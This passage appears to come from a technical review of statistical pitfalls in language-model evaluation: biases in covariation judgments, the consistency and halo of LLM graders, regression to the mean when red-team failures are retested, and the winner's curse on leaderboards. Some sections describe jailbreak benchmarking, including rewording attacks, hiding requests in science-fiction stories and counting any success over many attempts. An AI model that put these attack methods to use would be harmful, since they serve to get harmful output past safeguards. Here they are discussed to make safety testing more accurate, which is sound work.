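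A more specific reminder helped some models more than others. For the two choice tasks, Mai and colleagues told three open models to label each statement as positive or negative, calculate the proportion for each option and choose the option with the higher proportion. They also told the models that the total number of statements was irrelevant. For the ambiguous events, they asked the models to give alternative explanations and acknowledge uncertainty.

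They then tried to produce the same changes by altering the models' internal activity. They used sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into many components called features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared each feature's activity with and without the reminder, picked the ten features that changed most, and pushed the model's activity in the same direction while it wrote its answer. This technique, called steering, requires access to the model's internals.

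| | Chose the smaller group: original | With the reminder | With steering | Rating of a connection: original | With the reminder | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 17% | 25% | 35% | 5.94 | 4.90 | 4.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28% | 50% | 57% | 4.14 | 3.44 | 3.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 24% | 32% | 5.12 | 3.80 | 4.04 |

With the reminder, DeepSeek's model split its choices evenly between the groups, but Llama and Gemma still chose the larger group about three quarters of the time. Llama and Gemma may have miscounted, or they may have classified some acts differently from the researchers, such as "protested an unfair rule in the council", which could count as desirable or undesirable. Even a model that counted perfectly would have found a tie, and the reminder gave no rule for breaking one.

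The features provide less clear evidence about the cause. With the reminder, features related to undesirable behaviour became 9% to 17% more active in the animal task. Mai and colleagues suggest that the models had been giving too much weight to the frequent good acts. But the reminder mentions harmful, careless and irresponsible behaviour, which could activate those features directly. The researchers also tested a neutral reminder of similar length and found smaller or inconsistent changes, which rules out the reminder's length as the explanation but not its vocabulary.

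They also found that features for desirable acts were more than twice as active as those for undesirable ones. The statements contain 27 desirable acts and 12 undesirable ones, a ratio of 2.25, so an accurate reading of them could produce a similar imbalance.

The steering experiment also does not show that the selected features cause the bias. In Llama, steering with ten randomly chosen features raised the share choosing the smaller group from 17% to 29%, two thirds of the effect of the ten selected features. The selected features' advantage over random ones was greatest for the ambiguous events. If the selected features drove the preference for the larger group, steering them in reverse should have strengthened it. Instead the share choosing the smaller group barely moved, at 19%, and the number of invalid answers rose to 37.

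Steering can also make a model give invalid answers. At the chosen strength, Llama gave 5 invalid answers out of 100 in the animal task. At five times that strength it gave 37, and the share choosing the smaller group rose only from 35% to 36%.

The reminder is the simpler remedy for a developer, and it works on models whose internals the developer can't access. But both remedies are meant to produce an even split. In a real comparison, telling a model that the amount of evidence is irrelevant might prevent a covariation error, but it could also make the model give a small sample as much weight as a large one and so fail to allow for chance.

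### Tests that include real links

No published study appears to have repeated the patient-record test with treatments that helped or harmed, or with models that could reason before answering. Three studies from 2026 cover parts of that gap.

Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, tested models on 454 short stories containing valid and invalid claims. In the simplest set, which concerned associations, leading models rejected almost all of the invalid claims, but Claude 3.5 Haiku also rejected 60% of the valid ones. It would have looked excellent on a test made up entirely of invalid claims. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model from the same generation, had credited useless treatments with an effect in the patient-record test. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but they show why a model's answers to cases with no real link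 can't establish on their own whether it recognises real links.

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models with 48 students on problems involving two independent causes of one effect. Suppose a wet lawn could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If we know the lawn is wet and then learn that it rained, the sprinkler is less likely to have been on. People usually adjust too little for this, but most of the models adjusted more. If we know nothing about the lawn, learning that it rained should not change our view of the sprinkler. People often change it anyway, which resembles an illusory correlation. Most of the models avoided this error, but a minority made it.

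The models may have done well because the problems stated the causal relationships in words, so the models did not have to infer them from a list of cases. GPT-4o had a similar advantage in the cage problem, which supplied all the probabilities. Dettki and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning made many models less sensitive to irrelevant text in the prompt.

The third study did require models to learn from experience. In *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies* (Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt, 2026), models played rock–paper–scissors and chose one of two opponents, Sam or Alex, in each round. For the first 40 rounds, choosing the weaker opponent gave a 70% chance of winning. The opponents' strengths then reversed for another 40 rounds. In some conditions, the prompt described the initially weaker opponent, for example with the statement that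 Sam was "not very good at this game".

All four models in the study (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast) adapted less well to the reversal when the prompt included this description. GPT-5.2 and Grok were the least sensitive to the change. Extended reasoning had different effects in different models, so it was not a reliable fix. Some reliance on the description was reasonable, since it had been accurate for 40 rounds, but the later results contradicted it. Expectations influence people's judgments of covariation in a similar way. The same kind of problem could arise if a developer told a model which attacks usually succeed and then asked it to analyse results in which they no longer did.

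## Consistency and halo in graders' own scores

Researchers have measured two properties of working graders that bear on regression and covariation, although neither property is itself one of the human errors. The first is consistency, which is how closely a grader's scores agree when it reads the same answer again, and which helps determine how far extreme scores will move back towards the average. The second is halo, in which a grader's scores on separate criteria agree more than the work warrants. Halo appears to be the closest thing to an illusory correlation that anyone has measured in a grader.

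### How often graders agree with themselves

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models each grade the same material three times with the same prompts and settings. In one task, the models decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its article. In another, they compared two chatbots' conversations on questions from MT-Bench.

They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance matters most when one label is very common. If a grader calls 95% of answers safe, two readings with labels assigned at random in that proportion would still agree 90.5% of the time. A grader whose readings agreed 95% of the time would therefore have an alpha of about 0.47.

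| | Alpha: summaries | Alpha: MT-Bench | Accuracy on summaries: one run | Majority of three runs | Random sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.628 | 0.507 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.788 | 0.563 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

None of the graders reached 0.8, a common standard for good agreement. On MT-Bench, even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. We can't say whether people would do better, because the benchmarks record agreement between raters but not how consistent each rater is across repeated judgments.

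Haldar and Hockenmaier found that taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by one to three percentage points. Turning off random sampling, which makes a grader give the same answer every time, lowered accuracy by no more than the standard deviation between ordinary runs. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that turning sampling off harms accuracy.

### From consistency to regression

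We can't put these alphas into Kelley's formula, which needs the reliability of numerical scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured both verdicts and scores. For each of 29 questions, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two answers 50 times and scored each answer 50 times from 1 to 10.

On average, 13.6% of a grader's verdicts on a question differed from its most common verdict. These differences were concentrated in certain questions. The median rate per question was only 4% for one grader and 6% for the other, but about 28% of questions had a rate above 20%. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict made up no more than 44% of its trials. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so some of the changes may come from position bias rather than chance.

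For the numerical scores, Yagubyan calculated an intraclass correlation, which measures the kind of reliability Kelley's formula requires. It was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. If GPT-4o-mini scored an answer two points below the average, we would expect its score on a second reading to be about 1.2 points below the average, compared with about 1.5 points for GPT-4.1-mini.

The same graders would probably be more reliable on more varied material. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so there was little true variation to detect. The paper attributes 44.7% of the variance across both graders to random noise, which is more than either grader's own noise share (42% and 23%). The figure therefore probably includes something else, such as differences between the two answers to a question.

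Reliability also depends on the criterion and the scale, so a developer can't assume that a grader's reliability on one criterion holds for another. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) gave seven graders four versions of each grading prompt: the original and versions with typos, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. They used a statistical model to estimate how much of the variation in scores reflected the quality of the items. Reliability was between 0.83 and 0.93 for every grader on the relevance of a summary, but between 0.34 and 0.53 on whether a chatbot's reply was understandable. Understandability was a yes-or-no question, and most replies were probably understandable, which leaves little true variation. When Choi and colleagues replaced a three-point scale for naturalness with a five-point one, GPT-4o's reliability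 rose from 0.57 to 0.95.

All these studies had graders reread fixed answers. A developer who retests a model usually collects new answers, which adds another source of noise. Suppose the scores on a set of prompts have a variance of 10, of which 6 comes from lasting differences between prompts, 2 from differences between the model's answers to the same prompt, and 2 from the grader. If the grader rereads the same answers, the reliability is 8/10. If the model answers the prompts again, the reliability falls to 6/10, and extreme scores will regress twice as far toward the mean. Relying on a grader's self-consistency can therefore lead a developer to overestimate how stable scores will be on a retest.

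### Repeating a biased score

A grader can be highly consistent and still disagree with people. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But LLaMA's scores correlated only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters, and Qwen's only 0.340. On average, LLaMA's scores were 23 points too high and Qwen's were 9.5 points too high.

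*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) separates the sources of disagreement in more detail. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba's Qwen team graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each model graded each essay three times, giving a score from 0 to 200 on each of five criteria. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing its hypotheses and methods in advance. The table breaks down the variance of the total scores, which run from 0 to 1,000.

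| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and essay topics | 60.2% |
| Some graders being harsher than others overall | 16.7% |
| Graders' lasting disagreements about particular essays and topics | 15.3% |
| Differences between repeated readings by the same grader | 7.8% |

Averaging repeated readings reduces only the last of these, the variation between readings, which had a standard deviation of about 43 points. Averaging three readings would reduce it to 25 points, and averaging a hundred to about 4. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 189 points lower than the human reference on average, and a hundred readings would leave that gap unchanged. As Sunkavalli writes, "replication sharpens a biased estimate." The most lenient grader, Llama 3.3 70B, was 30 points above the reference.

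The reference is imperfect because it has a single score per essay, taken from correction websites, with no record of who gave it. However, the 219-point gap between the harshest and most lenient graders does not depend on the reference.

We can also use these figures to predict regression to the mean. Suppose a typical grader scores an essay 100 points above its own average. If it scores the essay again, we should expect a score about 91 points above that average. If another grader from the group scores the essay, we should expect a score about 72 points above the second grader's average, because the first grader's tendency to score that particular essay highly no longer counts. Switching graders between two rounds of a test therefore increases regression, even after correcting for how harsh each grader is.

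A new version of a grader can also shift every score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who upgraded the grader between two rounds could mistake the lower scores for a decline in the system under test.

### How much comes from the sampling temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its words. Sunkavalli used a temperature of 0.7 for the main experiment and repeated part of it at 0, the least random setting. Depending on the grader, temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeated readings, and one grader became completely consistent at 0. No grader's average score moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000, so lowering the temperature did not noticeably change how harsh or lenient the graders were.

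Lowering the temperature often leaves some inconsistency. In Yagubyan's experiment, it reduced the share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) sent about 500 grading questions a second time to two newer graders at a temperature of 0. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed 7.4% of its verdicts and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 12.1%.

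A temperature of 0 can also hide noise. If a grader's score depends on incidental wording in the prompt, a developer who only reruns the same prompt at that temperature won't see the score vary. Yagubyan found that rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

### Regression to the mean in the audit itself

In Sunkavalli's results, the graders averaged 62 points above the human score on the fifth of the Portuguese essays with the lowest human scores, and 216 points below it on the fifth with the highest. This pattern could easily be misread as the graders squeezing their scores towards the middle, favouring weak writers and penalising strong ones.

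Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern, because the lowest-scoring essays include some that their human rater scored too low by chance. To separate the two explanations, Sunkavalli took English essays that two trained people had scored independently, sorted them by the first person's score, and compared the graders' scores with those of the second person, whose errors had not influenced the sorting. The graders still compressed their scores on two of the four sets of essays, but they did not on the third, and they exaggerated the differences on the fourth. The effect was therefore real on some essays, but the figures for the Portuguese essays probably overstate it.

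### Measuring halo

Raters who like someone overall tend to rate them highly on everything, an effect called halo. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character agreed too closely to be believable.

A high correlation between two criteria is not enough to show halo, because good work is often good in several ways. People who write grammatically, for example, also tend to argue well. In Sunkavalli's audit, the average correlation between criteria was between 0.48 and 0.79 for the graders and 0.64 for the human scores on the same essays. A rater with no halo could produce any of these figures if the qualities are that closely related.

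Sunkavalli therefore first removed the predictable part of each score. A statistical model estimated each essay's overall quality, each grader's harshness and each criterion's difficulty, and calculated an expected score from them. Suppose the expected score for grammar is 120 and the grader gives 160. The residual is the difference, 40. If that grader tends to score the argument above expectation when it scores the grammar above expectation, the two residuals are correlated. Sunkavalli averaged this correlation over all ten pairs of criteria to get each grader's "residual halo".

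The average across the twelve graders was 0.264. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had the lowest value, at 0.15, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest, at 0.49.

Sunkavalli planned to compare the graders with the trained raters of two sets of English essays, whose residual halo averaged 0.148. The graders' halo exceeded this average by slightly more than the planned margin of 0.10, but the comparison was across different essays, languages and criteria. Sunkavalli then had eleven of the graders score the same English essays on the same criteria as the trained raters, and analysed both groups together. In this analysis, the graders showed less halo than the raters.

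| Essay set | Graders: range | Graders: median | Trained raters, analysed with the graders | Trained raters, analysed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.00–0.07 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.26 |

On each set, no grader had more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. However, the last two columns describe the same human raters, whose apparent halo rose sharply when the graders were added to the analysis.

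The method probably explains much of the rise. With eleven graders and two people in the analysis, the estimate of each essay's quality mostly reflects the graders' scores. A person who thinks more highly of an essay than the graders do will score it above expectation on every criterion. That person's residuals will then be correlated across criteria, even if they judged each criterion separately. Residual halo therefore mixes true halo with disagreement about how good the essay is. The second comparison may be as unfair to people as the first was to graders.

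Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and also acknowledges that the second comparison came after a reviewer criticized the first, and that the first might have gone unchecked if it had shown no excess halo. The audit does show that the graders' scores on different criteria moved together more than the statistical model predicted, and that this effect was much stronger in some graders than in others.

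### One criterion at a time

A common remedy for halo is to score each criterion in a separate call, without the grader's other scores in the context. Sunkavalli tested this with six of the cheaper graders on 125 essays. The median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six graders improved.

Scores with less halo are not necessarily more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two methods on 5,003 item-criterion pairs from nine human-labeled datasets. They measured accuracy, cost and consistency, but not halo.

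| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of separate calls on accuracy, all nine sets (percentage points) | −1.5 | −1.4 | −0.3 |
| The same, without the learner essays | +0.5 | +0.7 | −1.2 |
| Cost of separate calls relative to one call per item | 1.82 times | 1.79 times | 1.23 times |
| Verdicts that differed between the two methods | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
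| Verdicts that changed when the single call was repeated | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |

Separate calls did not improve accuracy overall, and the losses for Luna and Gemini came from one set of essays by English learners. Both graders scored those essays much lower than the human raters did. Seeing all the criteria at once made them somewhat less harsh and brought their scores closer to the human ones, so that gain may have little to do with halo. Without those essays, none of the three graders showed a statistically significant difference in accuracy between scoring the criteria separately and scoring them together.

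Switching methods changed more individual verdicts than repeating the same call did. However, the main runs of the two methods were eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could have contributed to the difference. A developer who switches methods halfway through a project should rescore the earlier results.

Removing halo might not improve accuracy. If good grammar and good argument tend to occur together, a grader with only a noisy impression of the grammar can reduce its error by taking the argument into account. Human labels may also contain halo. In one of the nine sets, human ratings of correctness and overall helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94, so telling the two apart can barely improve a grader's measured accuracy on that set. Separate calls are most useful when a developer wants to know how a model's scores differ across criteria, for example whether it is accurate but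 unhelpful, and less useful when only the total matters.

### Halo and judgments of covariation

An essay grader's scores on different criteria can agree too closely, which is called halo, even if the grader isn't assuming that good grammar goes with good arguments. An overall impression of the essay could affect every score, or the criteria could overlap in meaning. When a model writes five scores in one reply, the earlier scores are also part of the input for the later ones, and may make them more similar. Finally, the model may have learned from its training text that well-written essays are usually well argued, and rely on this when the argument is hard to assess. Only this last explanation involves an assumption about covariation, and the assumption could be correct.

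Sunkavalli's test of separate calls helps narrow down the causes. Separate calls removed the influence of the grader's other scores and any random leniency that a single reply had applied to all five criteria. Residual halo fell by about half, so these two probably caused a large part of it. The grader still read the whole essay in every call, so an overall impression or a learned belief could still affect its scores. The remaining half could come from any of the other causes or from disagreement about the essay's overall quality.

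Halo can nonetheless mislead someone who analyses the scores. Suppose a grader rates chatbot replies for how harmful and how detailed they are, and the two qualities are unrelated. If each quality has a variance of 2, and the grader's overall impression of each reply shifts both ratings equally, adding a variance of 1, the ratings will have a correlation of 1/3. An analyst, whether a person or a language model, could calculate that correlation correctly and still wrongly conclude that more detailed replies tend to be more harmful.

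## Selecting on noisy scores, and how to correct for it

A test pipeline produces regression to the mean whenever it picks cases by a noisy score and then measures them again. Accurate grading doesn't prevent this, so the design of the test or the analysis of its results has to correct for it.

### Retesting only the failures

Suppose a team has 1,000 red-team prompts. The model gives a harmful reply to 200 of them half the time and to the other 800 5% of the time, but the team doesn't know which prompts are which. It runs each prompt once and gets about 140 harmful replies, 100 from the 200 and 40 from the 800.

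The team then makes a change that has no effect and reruns the 140 prompts that failed. About 50 of the 100 risky prompts and 2 of the other 40 fail again, a failure rate of 37%. The change seems to have removed 88 of the 140 failures. But if the team also reran the 860 prompts that passed the first time, about 88 of them would now fail. That group includes the other half of the risky prompts, which passed by luck. The overall failure rate would still be 14%.

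Kelley's formula gives the same result. If a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the mean is 0.14. The true failure rates have a variance of 0.0324 and the single results have a variance of 0.1204, so the reliability is 0.27. A prompt that failed once therefore has an expected retest score of 0.14 + 0.27 × 0.86, or 0.37.

In real safety tests, too, the overall failure rate can stay stable while the list of failing prompts changes. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested two small models on 5,694 prompts, running each prompt 5 times in one test and 150 times in another. Qwen 2.5 7B gave unsafe replies 7.50% of the time in the short test and 7.54% in the long one, but the number of prompts that got at least one unsafe reply rose from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the rate was 0.63% in both tests, while the number of such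 prompts rose from 84 to 290.

These figures also imply that Qwen's failing prompts failed about 55% of the time in the short test and 28% in the long one. The rate fell because the longer test added many rarely failing prompts to this group, not because the model had changed. A team that tracks the failure rate among failing prompts could therefore report an improvement just by running more trials.

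### Counting any success among many attempts

Some attack success rates have selection built in, because testers try each request several times and count it as a success if any reply is harmful. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attack that works 1% of the time scores about 60% if testers allow it 90 attempts. A team that finds failures with 90 attempts per prompt and retests with one will therefore see a large drop in the attack's success rate, even if the team's changes had no effect.

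Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, with no jailbreak. The same requests had a 0% success rate in their main benchmark. After 100 attempts, a Qwen3-30B grader counted half of the requests as successes, and a program that looked for refusal phrases counted all of them. Some replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request, so part of the rise may come from misjudged replies. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 such replies.

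Changing the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. Against Vicuna-7B, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request led one that hides it in a science-fiction story by 32 percentage points. The rewording attack could generate up to 25 replies per request, and the story attack only one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack up to five, the rewording attack trailed by 50 points. They also changed how it searched for wordings, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

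### The winner's curse

Leaderboards rank models by noisy scores. The top model is probably good, but it was probably also lucky with the tasks in the benchmark, so its score tends to overstate its ability. This is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the value of the prize.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, define the bias at each rank as

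bias at rank k = average of (observed score − true score) for the model that lands at rank k

The average is over imaginary repetitions of the benchmark with new tasks, so a different model may rank kth each time. Each model's own score is correct on average, so the bias comes entirely from sorting. Among equally good models, the scores near the top are too high and those near the bottom are too low.

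In a simulation with two models, the winning score overstated the winner's ability much more when the models were closely matched. When one model could solve 50% of tasks and the other 50.5%, and each attempted 500 tasks, the winning score averaged 51.5%, but the winners' true ability averaged 50.3%. The worse model won 43% of the time. When the better model could solve 60%, it almost always won, and the winning score exceeded the winner's true ability by less than 0.01 percentage points on average.

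For closely matched models, the bias is roughly proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of tasks. Halving it therefore takes about four times as many tasks.

### Estimating the bias with a bootstrap

Nobody knows the models' true scores, so Xu and colleagues use a bootstrap, a method that treats the observed results as the whole population and draws samples from them. They start with a table that has a row for each task and a column for each model, then follow these steps:

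1. Draw m rows at random, returning each row before drawing the next. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, m is 268 (500 to the power 0.9, rounded down).
2. Rank the models by their average scores on the drawn rows.
3. Take the model at rank k and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn rows.
4. Repeat the first three steps 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because scores from 268 tasks are noisier than scores from 500.
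6. Subtract the result from the published score at rank k.

Drawing whole rows ensures that every model is scored on the same tasks in each sample, as in the real benchmark. A standard bootstrap would draw N rows, but two equally good models will usually have slightly different scores by chance, and a standard bootstrap treats that difference as real. Drawing fewer rows makes the noise larger relative to such differences, so the two models swap ranks more often. If too few rows are drawn, the noise also hides real differences.

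Xu and colleagues tested this on 100 artificial benchmarks with known true scores. The top score was 1.41 points too high on average. The standard bootstrap reduced the error to 0.46 points, and the m-out-of-N bootstrap reduced it to 0.21.

### How much leaderboards overstate the winner

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can resolve 500 real software issues. In the February 2026 snapshot that Xu and colleagues used, two of the 173 systems tied for first place with 79.2%. The bootstrap lowered both scores by 0.90 points, to 78.3%. The 0.90 points is the average adjustment for the two tied positions, and the adjustment for first place alone was 1.12 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.90 points.

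The same samples show how uncertain the order is. For each system, Xu and colleagues found a range of ranks that included its rank in at least 80% of the samples. The range was first to sixth for both leaders. The researchers then grouped neighbouring systems whose ranges all shared at least one rank, which put 13 of the 173 in the top tier. With 95% ranges, the top tier grew to 24.

Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point in seven. The largest adjustment was for the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has only 50 tasks. Its top tier contained 19 of 81 models.

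To check the method on real data, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half, ranked the models on one half, and compared the winner's score with its score on the other half. They repeated this 200 times per benchmark. The average error in the winning score was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it. These errors are larger than those on the full benchmarks because each ranking used only half the tasks.

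### Benchmarks scored by language models

Two of the 14 benchmarks used language-model graders throughout. In AlpacaEval 2, the grader compares each model's answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. In WildBench, the grader scores answers from 1 to 10 using a checklist.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
| Prompts | 805 | 988 |
| Models ranked | 208 | 63 |
| Published top score | 77.83% | 79.81% |
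| Adjusted top score | 77.29% | 79.71% |
| Models in the top tier | 3 | 2 |
| Error in the split test, before correction | 0.96 points | 0.14 points |
| Error in the split test, after correction | 0.11 points | −0.03 points |

The winner's curse was small on both benchmarks. They have more prompts than the others, and their graders can give intermediate scores, which usually vary less from prompt to prompt than pass-or-fail scores.

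The graders may still have been inaccurate. Xu and colleagues used the published grades without rerunning the graders or generating new answers, and they say that the variation from those steps needs a separate assessment. The bootstrap reflects some of this variation, since random grading errors on individual prompts make the scores vary more from row to row. But if a grader consistently gives higher scores to one model's style, that model benefits in every sample of prompts, so the bootstrap can't detect the bias.

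### What the correction assumes

The method assumes that the tasks are independent random draws from one population and that the set of models is fixed. The proof also assumes that the models fall into groups of exactly equal ability, with clear gaps between the groups, which Xu and colleagues describe as an idealisation.

Real tasks often come in clusters. The 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 code repositories, and a system that works well with one repository's code may do well on all its issues. When Xu and colleagues accounted for this clustering, the adjustment for first place barely changed (from 1.12 to 1.16 points), but the top tier shrank from 13 systems to 4. On a telecom customer service benchmark, the adjustment rose from 0.18 to 1.05 points, though the second figure is very rough because there were only three clusters.

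The correction can also go too far when the leader really is well ahead. In the split test, it increased the average error on the two benchmarks with the clearest leaders of the 14, the telecom benchmark and the pooled version of LiveBench. The correction doesn't account for contamination, where a model has seen the tasks in training, or for developers who test many versions and publish only the best.

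The bias can be larger when a pipeline makes many selections, each based on little evidence. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models ten times on each prompt of 16 benchmarks to estimate how accurate a system could be if it sent every prompt to the model most likely to answer it correctly. Picking the model with the best ten-run average on each prompt, and reporting that average, inflated the estimated accuracy by up to 8.7%. A program could check the benchmark answers, so this bias did not depend on an unreliable grader.

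Choosing among fixes has the same problem. Suppose a team tries ten fixes, none of which works, so the true failure rate stays at 14%. The team tests each fix on a different random set of 200 prompts. On average, the best-looking fix will have a measured failure rate of about 10% and will seem to have removed more than a quarter of the failures. The team can avoid this error by testing that fix again on new prompts and reporting only the second result.

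### Comparison arms and fresh prompts

Health-care evaluators often face the retesting problem because many programmes enrol patients after an expensive year. *Digital health tools and point solutions* describes vendors who compare patients' costs with the previous year's, when the patients had a heart attack or another acute event. Costs would have fallen even without the programme, so the vendors are likely to overstate their savings.

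The usual remedy is a comparison group. *Cost and Utilization Implications of a Health Plan's Home-Based Palliative Care Program* reports that costs fell both among patients in the programme and among similar patients who received usual care. Without the comparison group, the programme would have looked like a success. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* stresses that the groups must be equivalent, which is hard to achieve when doctors or patients choose who takes part.

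This is easier with language models, because a team can send the same prompt to both the old system and the new one. The team would rerun all 140 failures on both systems and compare the new results, ignoring the original run. It could also draw fresh prompts from the same source as the original 1,000 and run them on both systems. The table applies both methods to the worked case and adds two other possibilities. In one, the fix halves the failure rate of every prompt. In the other, the new system is no safer overall, but its 200 risky prompts are unrelated to the old system's.

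| Comparison (old system → new system) | The fix does nothing | The fix halves every failure rate | Same overall rate, different risky prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 140 failures: original run → retest | 100% → 37% | 100% → 19% | 100% → 14% |
| The 140 failures: both systems rerun | 37% → 37% | 37% → 19% | 37% → 14% |
| 1,000 fresh prompts: both systems | 14% → 14% | 14% → 7% | 14% → 14% |

The comparison arm gives the right answer in the first two cases. In the third, it correctly measures an improvement on the 140 prompts, but the team would be wrong to expect the same improvement on other prompts. The 140 reflect the old system's weaknesses, much as OpenAI's benchmark of difficult cases reflects those of its older models. The team can avoid this problem by testing on new prompts.

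A comparison arm also needs enough data. With one run of 140 prompts on each system, a difference of up to about 10 percentage points could be due to chance. The team must also use the same grader for both systems.

Testing a fix on fresh prompts is inefficient when failures are rare. At Gemma's unsafe-response rate of 0.63%, a thousand fresh prompts would produce about six failures, too few to tell whether a fix had halved the rate. The new prompts must also be as difficult as the old ones. If testers have used up their best ideas, the second set will be easier and any fix will appear to work.

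Rewording the failed prompts brings back the selection problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested models on 136 families of four similar prompts, with six runs of each prompt. Across the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failures had failures on only one of the four prompts. If a team reworded a failed prompt and the fixed model passed, the old model might well have passed the reworded prompt too.

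Chance is only part of the reason. In one family of spatial reasoning problems, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, so that version must have been harder. These were tests of ability, and safety prompts may behave differently. In either case, the precaution is to run the reworded prompts on the old system as well.

### More runs before selection

Running each prompt several times before picking the failures makes the selection depend less on luck. In the worked case, if the team ran every prompt five times and picked those that failed at least three times, it would get about 101 prompts, nearly all of them risky. These prompts would fail 69% of the time in the runs used to pick them and 50% of the time on a retest with nothing changed. This false improvement of 19 percentage points is much smaller than the drop from 100% to 37%.

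Running each prompt five times takes five times as much compute as running it once, and the stricter rule misses half of the 200 risky prompts. Even with a looser rule, five runs would miss many rare failures. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of passing all five runs, and a 22% chance of passing all of them even if there were 150.

### Shrinkage towards the group mean

Shrinkage corrects the scores by calculation, without collecting a new baseline. In the worked case, Kelley's formula moves the estimated failure rate from 100% to 37% for a failed prompt and from 0% to 10% for a passed one. The team would therefore expect about 52 of the 140 failed prompts to fail again without a fix. If only 26 fail after a fix, 88 of the 114 new passes are probably regression, and the other 26 are evidence that the fix worked.

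But the team can't calculate the reliability from a single run. The same 140 failures could have come from 1,000 prompts that each fail 14% of the time, which would give a retest rate of 14%, or from 140 prompts that always fail, which would give 100%. The team can estimate the reliability by running the unchanged system again and correlating the two runs, but that second run already provides the data for a comparison arm.

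Shrinkage also works well only when it is based on the right group. Xu and colleagues tried a form of it on their artificial leaderboards, and it removed only 22% of the bias in the top score, compared with 85% for the m-out-of-N bootstrap. This is probably because the 173 models differed widely in ability, so their scores looked reliable as a whole and the method adjusted them very little, even though luck accounted for much more of the difference in scores among the closely matched models at the top.

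Another method, which estimates the bias by repeatedly splitting the tasks, removed nearly all of it, but its corrections varied more from one benchmark to the next. The typical error in the top score was 1.97 points with no correction, 1.75 with shrinkage, 1.64 with splitting and 1.55 with the bootstrap. Even a good correction for selection therefore leaves much of the noise in a single score.

### When a rare failure is real

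Shrinkage improves estimates on average, but it can hide the cases that matter most in red-teaming. If one more prompt in the worked case made the model give usable instructions for a nerve agent every time, Kelley's formula would put the prompt's failure rate at 37% after one failure. After five failures in five runs, when the reliability has risen to 0.65, the estimate would still be only 70%.

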